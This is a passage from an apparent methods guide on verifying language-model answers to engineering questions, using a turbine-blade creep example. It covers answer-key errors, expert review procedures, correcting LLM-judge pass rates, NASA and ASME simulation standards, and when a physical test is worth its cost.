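Engineering did badly in this review. Among the questions that the first stage didn't confirm, reviewers marked most engineering problems and answers as uncertain rather than wrong. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so flawed engineering questions couldn't be repaired. The 27.6% therefore partly reflects the limits of the team's expertise and methods.

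### When the model and the key disagree

The better a model is, the larger the share of its disagreements with the answer key that come from errors in the key. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 keys are wrong, and a model's wrong answers never match them.

| True accuracy of the model | Disagreements with the key | Model is right | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 50 (9%) | 45% |
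| 95% | 145 | 95 (66%) | 85.5% |

An evaluator can treat nearly every disagreement between the weaker model and the answer key as a model error, but about two-thirds of the stronger model's apparent errors are errors in the key. Before counting these disagreements against the stronger model, the evaluator should have someone solve a sample of the disputed questions again without seeing either answer. The sample should also include questions on which the model and the key agree, since both can be wrong.

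The same thing could happen with the turbine blade. If an evaluator treated the sample answer's 10,000 hours as the correct answer, a model that declined to state the blade's life without cooling data would score zero, although its answer would be better.

### How often people detect errors

In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students at one university to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1. The solutions answered multiple-choice questions on basic mechanics and electromagnetism, and two were wrong. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%), but 12 of those 16 rejections concerned a single question.

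GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answers to the two faulty questions in most of 100 repeated trials, so asking it again would rarely have exposed the errors. About nine in ten students rejected those answers. This supports using a human checker, at least for problems the checker can solve. The result is weak evidence about the sample answer, because these students could work out each answer with first-year physics.

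Students tended to do worse the more often they used AI, with a correlation of −0.36. With 38 people and four questions, the study can't show why. Heavy use might make students less critical, or students who find the subject difficult might use AI more.

Clear wording can also hide errors. Deutsch and Oca cite an earlier study in which participants missed the errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions almost 40% of the time. The participants often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

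Experts catch some kinds of error much more reliably than others. They caught every planted wrong number in EngTrace, where they could solve the problems by hand, but at first labelled only 60.8% of DeepFact's hidden claims correctly. The sample answer's main fault is closer to DeepFact's subtle changes of meaning than to EngTrace's wrong numbers.

Experts may notice an error without changing their rating. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw assessments by language models, some with planted errors. Their average agreement score was 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for correct assessments, but they rarely changed their own ratings. Keeping a rating makes sense when the criticism is false, but they also changed only 16% of their ratings when the assessment was correct. An evaluator who looks only at final ratings could therefore miss much of what the experts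 noticed.

### A procedure for expert review

An evaluator or engineer who can afford two reviewers could proceed as follows.

1. Match each claim to a specialist. For the sample answer, a heat transfer engineer would judge the cooling effectiveness and the metal temperature, and a materials engineer would judge the creep data. Reviewers should be free to decline. In the physics audit, the PhD students could skip up to 15 questions outside their expertise.
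2. Hide who or what wrote the answer, as in the superconductivity study, so that the reviewers' opinion of a particular model doesn't affect their grades. Listing the claims in plain sentences also removes some of the persuasive effect of the original wording.
3. Get an independent estimate first. The reviewers receive the question without the answer and write down their method, a plausible range for the result and any missing information. Only then do they see the answer and its sources. A cooling specialist might write "1,100 to 1,300 K, depending on film cooling at the root", which would already show that 1,190 K is a guess.
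4. Have the two reviewers work separately, and ask a third to settle disagreements. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the decisions of particular characters, used three experts and a hidden answer key. All three chose the key's answer on 157 of 176 questions, and two of three did so on the rest. A fourth expert then approved all 19 disputed answers, but could see the key, so that last decision was less independent.
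5. Record the reasons before any discussion. The three reviewers in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) examined 400 test cases without seeing each other's answers or the models' judgements, and wrote down their reasons when they resolved disputes. By contrast, the records of five specialists who screened questions for *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) don't explain their disagreements, so nobody can tell whether a low score meant a wrong formula or an unclear question.
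6. Insert known errors to find out how many the reviewers detect. They should know that the batch contains tests, but not which claims are affected.

The third reviewer should see both reviewers' reasons without their names. A majority vote can't settle a dispute caused by missing data, so the claim remains unresolved in that case.

### Measuring detection with inserted errors

Suppose an evaluator puts 20 known errors into a batch of 100 claims from several engineering answers. Ten are slips in arithmetic or units. The other ten are wrong definitions or assumptions, such as a film effectiveness in place of an overall one. Two reviewers check the batch separately, with these invented results:

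| Inserted error | Number | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or units | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Definition or assumption | 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 14 | 16 |

Each reviewer found 70% of the 20 errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%, or about two errors. Both missed four, all of them errors in definitions or assumptions, because an error that is hard for one person to find tends to be hard for another. Their detection rates also differed between the two kinds of error, which the overall rate of 70% doesn't show.

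Together, the reviewers caught 60% of the inserted errors in definitions or assumptions. If they also found six genuine errors of this kind, the estimated total of genuine errors is 6 / 0.60 = 10, so about four would remain undetected.

Ten inserted errors are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, so the number of undetected errors could be from one to 13. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 inserted errors of this kind. An evaluator with thousands of answers can collect that many over time, but an engineer with one answer has to rely on results from similar reviews.

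The method also assumes that the inserted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones, so mistakes from earlier model answers work better than invented ones. The batch should contain claims known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would detect every error. After the test, the evaluator has to remove the inserted errors so that nobody uses them by accident.

### Hours and costs

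The time a reviewer spends per item depends on the task, and ranges from a few minutes for a question in Humanity's Last Exam to about 25 minutes for a claim in the DeepFact study. Ansari and colleagues don't report how many hours their physics audit took.

At 25 minutes per claim, checking the sample answer's 13 claims would take one reviewer about 5.4 hours and two reviewers almost 11. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, two reviewers would cost about $1,600, excluding any third opinion or simulation. If they checked only the three claims that most need a specialist (whether the effectiveness applies to this blade, whether the root is at the calculated temperature, and whether the creep data suit the alloy), the total would fall to 2.5 hours and $375. These figures are rough because the DeepFact specialists were checking claims against papers, and checking an engineering assumption may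 take much longer.

If an evaluator pays $1,600 for a reviewed reference solution and uses it to grade 100 models, the cost is $16 per answer. An error in that solution would affect all 100 grades, which is a good reason to pay for a second reviewer.

### When no available expert can judge the answer

Some answers would take weeks for any available expert to check. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of CritPt's 70 questions unreviewed because they lacked people and expertise in the required subfields. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 uncertain questions with the kind of specialist needed to resolve it, so that others could continue the work.

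The blade question could become this difficult if the user added film cooling, a ceramic coating and a new alloy. The cooling specialist would need weeks to simulate the flow and metal together, and the materials specialist might have no creep tests longer than 1,000 hours. Both could read the answer in an hour and say whether the blade resembled ones they knew, but asking ten more specialists for the same opinion wouldn't replace the simulation or longer creep tests.

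In a day, the reviewers could still reject an answer that breaks a basic limit, give a range for the metal temperature, and identify the calculation or measurement that would settle the question. If the answer falls within their range, it remains unresolved until someone does that work.

Dividing the answer among specialists makes each part easier to judge, but someone also has to check how the parts fit together. Otherwise, the cooling specialist might approve a temperature for the middle of the blade, the structural engineer might approve a stress for the root, and nobody would notice that the creep life was calculated from values at two different places.

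## Combining the checks into a verdict

Someone who puts the findings on separate claims back together needs a common scale for them. Four verdicts are enough for a single claim:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The claim passed a check that covered all of it and would very probably have exposed a mistake |
| Consistent with the evidence | The claim passed a real test, but a wrong claim could have passed it too |
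| Unresolved | No available check could test the claim, or the checks disagree |
| Refuted | A check contradicts the claim by more than the check's own error |

In the constructed sample answer, the Larson–Miller constant of 20 is consistent with the evidence, because it is the usual value and a constant of 25 gives an absurdly short life. But constants of 21 and 19 would give lives of 1,000 and 100,000 hours. Neither is absurd, so only the original creep data can confirm the 20.

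### The verdict on the sample answer

| No. | Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A paper reports a cooling effectiveness of 0.60 | Refuted as the answer uses it | The paper's 0.60 is a film effectiveness |
| 2 | The value applies to this blade | Unresolved | An overall value of 0.60 is typical, but nobody has data on this blade |
| 3 | The stress formula | Confirmed | Adding up slices gives the same result |
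| 4 | Only the centrifugal load matters | Unresolved | Nobody has calculated the stress from bending or uneven temperature |
| 5 | The root stress is 272 MPa | Confirmed for the centrifugal load, unresolved for the total | See claim 4 |
| 6 | The temperature formula | Confirmed | It follows from the definition of effectiveness |
| 7 | The metal temperature is 1,190 K | Unresolved | The wall model gives 1,240 K at the outer surface but leaves out film cooling |
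| 8 | The root is at this temperature | Unresolved | It depends on film cooling near the root |
| 9 | The Larson–Miller formula holds with C = 20 | Consistent with the evidence | 20 is the usual constant |
| 10 | The parameter is 28,560 | Unresolved | The user hasn't named the alloy |
| 11 | Speed and temperatures stay constant | Unresolved | There are no operating records |
| 12 | The creep life is 10,000 hours | Unresolved | The arithmetic is right, but several inputs are open |
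| 13 | The blade can run for 10,000 hours | Refuted for any operator who requires a margin | The formula gives the time to rupture |

An answer is no stronger than the weakest claim its conclusion depends on. The computed life depends on the metal temperature, which the checker hasn't confirmed, so it is unresolved no matter how many other claims have been confirmed. The wrong citation removes the support for the computed life but doesn't show that it is wrong.

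The chance that all the claims behind a conclusion are true is at most that of the least likely claim, and it can be lower. If a conclusion needs two claims that are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that both are true is between 60% and 80%, depending on how the claims are related. It is 64% if they are independent.

An engineer needs something shorter than the table, with a decision in it:

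> We don't recommend using 10,000 hours as a service life. The centrifugal stress of 272 MPa is correct for a constant cross-section, but the metal temperature of 1,190 K has no valid source. With assumed heat transfer coefficients and no film cooling, the outer surface reaches 1,240 K, where the same formula gives 1,090 hours. To determine the service life, we need the positions of the film-cooling holes, the coolant flow, the alloy and its creep data, and a measured or simulated temperature at the root.

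### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose 60% of a model's answers to similar questions are right, and a check passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, 57 right ones and 12 wrong ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that an answer is right from 60% to 57/69, or about 83%.

A second check helps only to the extent that it can reject answers the first check passed. If it is independent, it passes 95% of the 57 right answers and 30% of the 12 wrong ones, which leaves 54.15 right and 3.6 wrong. If it repeats the first check's inputs and assumptions, it passes all 69 answers again.

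| Result of the checks | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| No check yet | 60% |
| One pass | 83% |
| Two passes, second check repeats the first | 83% |
| Two passes, second check copies the first half the time | 88% |
| Two passes, checks independent | 94% |
| One failure | 10% |

The third and fourth rows show the usual situation with model judges, which often make the same mistakes. Failing this check changes the probability that an answer is right more than passing it does, because the check rarely rejects a right answer.

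The pass rates must also match the type of error suspected. Suppose that most of the model's wrong answers have correct arithmetic but a bad assumption, so that recomputation passes 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A pass then raises the probability that an answer is right from 60% to only 62%. Recomputing the sample answer tells us about as little, because its problem was not in the arithmetic.

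Four independent passes of the original check would raise the probability that the answer is right to 99.3%. A single check that passes 95% of right answers but only 1% of wrong ones would do the same. Four independent checks are hard to find, so it is often better to spend the money on one strict check, such as a measurement.

### Scoring when some answers stay unresolved

In the earlier example of 100 answers, with 50 confirmed, 30 refuted and 20 unresolved, the model's accuracy is 50% if all the unresolved answers are wrong and 70% if they are all right. Leaving them out gives 62.5%, which is accurate only if the model did as well on the unresolved questions as on the others. Answers that are merely consistent with the evidence count as unresolved in this calculation.

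That assumption is probably too favourable. An answer often stays unresolved because checking it would take a simulation, unpublished data or a rare specialist, and the model had none of these when it answered. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the related argument that the first widely used AI systems did work people can check in seconds, such as chat and short code, while checking becomes the bottleneck for longer tasks with higher stakes. The paper presents an economic theory and doesn't measure how often unresolved answers are wrong. Some answers stay unresolved for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a paywall.

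How an evaluator scores unresolved answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model has 55 answers confirmed, 40 refuted and 5 unresolved, so its accuracy lies between 55% and 60%. The first model leads by 62.5% to 57.9% if the evaluator leaves out unresolved answers, but the second leads by 55% to 50% if they count as wrong. Leaving them out also rewards a model for writing answers that nobody can check. The evaluator should report all three counts and the range for each model, and say that these results don't show which model is better.

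The evaluator can narrow the range by fully checking a random sample of the unresolved answers. If two of five were right, the estimate for the first model would be 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 58%. Five answers are too few for a precise figure but enough to show whether 62.5% is plausible.

### Correcting the pass rate of an imperfect checker

The range above assumes that every "confirmed" and "refuted" is correct. An automatic checker makes mistakes in both directions, so its pass rate needs a correction like the one that turned 62% into 60% in the earlier example of a grader. Statisticians call the share of right answers that pass the sensitivity, and the share of wrong answers that fail the specificity. If a fraction θ of the answers is right, the expected pass rate is

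pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The check from the probability example has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. If 69% of answers pass, then θ = (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39/0.65 = 60%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978.

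*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected pass rate is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. For this checker, the dividing line is a true accuracy of 86%. A model that is right 40% of the time gets a pass rate of 56%, while one that is right 95% of the time gets 92%. The checker also shrinks differences between models, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 6.5.

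The corrected figure is less precise than it looks because the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled. With 100 graded answers and 200 labelled answers, half of them correct, the formula that Lee and colleagues recommend gives a 95% interval from about 43% to 75%. Grading an unlimited number of answers with the same labels would narrow it only to about 53–67%. Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 labelled answers give an interval narrower than 10 points, but there the pass rate equals the share of wrong answers that pass, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval cannot extend below it. Most evaluators will need more than 200 labels to get an interval that narrow.

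The correction can go wrong in several ways:

- **The checker barely separates right from wrong.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a checker passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.1, and one extra point in the pass rate adds ten points to the estimate.
- **The error rates change from one model to the next.** A newer model may write more convincing wrong answers. If 40% of them passed instead of 30%, a pass rate of 69% would imply an accuracy of 53%. The labelled set can have a different share of right answers from the test set, but the checker has to make mistakes at the same rates in both.
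- **The checker finds nothing.** In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge that looked for faults in AI agents' transactions reported none in one batch. Someone who has only that zero can't put a limit on the true rate. If human labels showed that the judge finds 20% of faults, no reports in 300 cases would limit the rate to about 5%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, it had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and the study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. The study assumed the rates were constant and rightly lists this as a limitation, because 164 pairs can't represent every kind of comment.

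### Matching the effort to the consequence

Engineers already have standards for deciding how much checking a simulation needs. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides by the committee behind the standard V&V 40, treats the risk of using a model as a combination of how much the model influences the decision and how much harm follows if the model is wrong. The higher the risk, the more evidence the user needs. CMAC's *Stage 3*, guidance from a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, applies the same rule.

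NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) rates influence and consequence on five-step scales and combines them in a matrix. A model's influence depends on what other information is available, ranging from "controlling" if there is none to negligible if there are ample test data from the real system. The table applies the matrix to some possible uses of the sample answer.

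| Use of the answer | Other information | Influence | Consequence of an error | NASA's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which blade design to study first | None | Controlling | Negligible | No critical need for the standard |
| Deciding how long to run a test rig | None | Controlling | Significant | Follow the whole standard |
| Setting a replacement interval for an aircraft engine | None | Controlling | Catastrophic | Follow the whole standard |
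| Setting the same interval | Ample tests of the same engine | Negligible | Catastrophic | Managers decide how much to follow |

An engineer can therefore reduce the risk without improving the answer, by collecting other evidence or by using the answer for something less dangerous. The ASME slides recommend a less dangerous use when a checking plan isn't achievable, and CMAC's *Stage 7* recommends further development or validation. The blade's operator could plan an early inspection from the answer and postpone the decision on the blade's full life.

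NASA also grades the evidence on eleven factors, from 0 ("insufficient evidence") to 4, and advises against combining the grades. The wall model would do well on sensitivity, because the earlier calculations varied several of its inputs. But its heat transfer coefficients are assumed, so it would get 0 for the origin of its inputs, and an average would hide that 0. The 2024 standard explicitly leaves the required grades to each project, although NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, writes that NASA prescribes one for each risk.

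*Trustworthiness in Simulation*, from the simulation software vendor ESRD, objects that a model can comply with the ASME and NASA standards and still lack error figures for the decision at hand. This is true of NASA's standard, which accepts a clear statement that no uncertainty estimate exists. But the decision maker then at least knows that the estimate is missing, whereas the sample answer doesn't disclose this.

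These standards cover simulations, and a language model's answer does not fit them neatly. The handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026) applies the same approach to AI that predicts how a real system will behave, but largely excludes generative chatbots. The sample answer falls into both categories, since it comes from a chatbot and predicts how a real blade will behave. The sensible course is to apply the standard to the calculation, regardless of its source.

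*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes a framework for complex models, including machine learning, in safety-critical work. ALARP is the safety principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The framework weighs the expected loss from a model's wrong outputs against the model's benefits and the risk of existing practice, and the paper applies it to the automatic sorting of weld X-rays. An operator who rejects a language model's estimate should likewise ask how reliable the alternative is, since a rule of thumb for blade life can also be wrong.

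### What to record

An earlier edition of NASA's standard, quoted in NASA's software handbook, calls for engineers to document whatever they did and to state clearly if they did nothing. A colleague who reads only "temperature checked" can't repeat the check or tell what it missed. The next table lists what to record, with entries for the wall model. Much of it follows the current standard. The first row matters because developers update their models, so the same question may get a different answer next month.

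| What to record | Entry for the wall model |
|---|---|
| Question, answer, model version, date and tools | Saved copies of the question and the answer |
| Exact claim | The metal at the root is at 1,190 K |
| Rule for passing, written before the check | The hottest metal must not exceed 1,205 K by more than the error |
| Inputs, units and sources | 1,700 K and 850 K from the user; coefficients, thickness and conductivity assumed |
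| Inputs shared with the answer | Gas and coolant temperatures |
| Software, version, settings and warnings | Hand calculation |
| Result | 1,240 K outside, 1,198 K on average |
| Uncertainty and main cause | 1,193–1,278 K outside if the gas-side coefficient is uncertain by 20% |
| What nobody checked | Film cooling, heat flow along the blade |
| Checker, qualifications and disagreements | Names, and any objection in the objector's own words |
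| Verdict, and what would change it | Unresolved; a drawing of the cooling holes |

NASA also requires a warning on results from a model used outside its tested range. The warning must give the limit, how far the user exceeded it and the likely effect. If the creep tests behind the 28,560 figure stopped at 1,000 hours, the 10,000-hour life should carry such a warning.

### When to stop and order a physical test

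Checking can stop when a check refutes a claim the conclusion depends on, or when no affordable check could change the decision. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* uses the value of information, the expected saving from learning something before deciding. Suppose that after one passed check the blade has an 83% chance of lasting until the next inspection, that a failure would cost $2 million, and that replacing the blade now would cost $100,000. These figures are invented.

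Running the blade has an expected cost of about $348,000, so the operator should replace it. A second independent pass would reduce the chance of failure to 6% and the expected cost to about $125,000, which is still too high to justify running the blade. That check alone is worth nothing because it can't change the decision. A second and third pass together would reduce the chance of failure to 2%, and the operator could then run the blade, so the pair of checks is worth up to about $45,000.

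A physical test that settled the question would be worth up to $83,000. If the test cost $150,000, replacing the blade would be cheaper. If the same result applied to 50 identical blades, the test would be worth up to about $4.1 million. A test therefore makes most sense when many parts depend on the result, or when the operator has no cheap and safe alternative.

A test is also warranted when every remaining check would depend on the same missing number. For the blade wall, that number is the gas-side coefficient, which more simulations can't determine and more experts can only guess. Measuring the metal temperature at the root would remove the need for it, if the measurement's uncertainty is well below the 15 K between the sample answer and the operator's limit.

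The test can be shorter than 10,000 hours. Once the user has named the alloy, a laboratory can load a specimen to 272 MPa at 1,250 K. If the parameter of 28,560 and the constant of 20 are both right, the specimen should rupture after about 705 hours, or about a month. If the constant were 21 instead, it would rupture after about 70 hours. Specimens of one alloy vary, so the laboratory should test several. Even then, a month-long test at a higher temperature can miss damage that develops slowly.

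A simulation can help choose the test. ASME's *VVUQ 40.1* (2026) is a worked example in which a simulation identifies the worst-case size of an artificial knee part for fatigue testing. For the blade, a simulation could show where to place the temperature sensors, even if nobody trusts the exact temperatures it predicts.

The test data need as much scrutiny as the simulation. Comparing the two can lead engineers to reject a valid model or accept an invalid one, and NASA considers accepting an invalid model potentially the most dangerous mistake. It can happen when errors in the measurements match errors in the model, because nobody sees a reason to look further when the results agree. For example, a nearby hot or cold object can distort a temperature reading, and an instrument in the gas can change the flow around it. NASA recommends that modelers and testers discuss the instruments and methods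 fully, but not exchange results until each side has checked its own.
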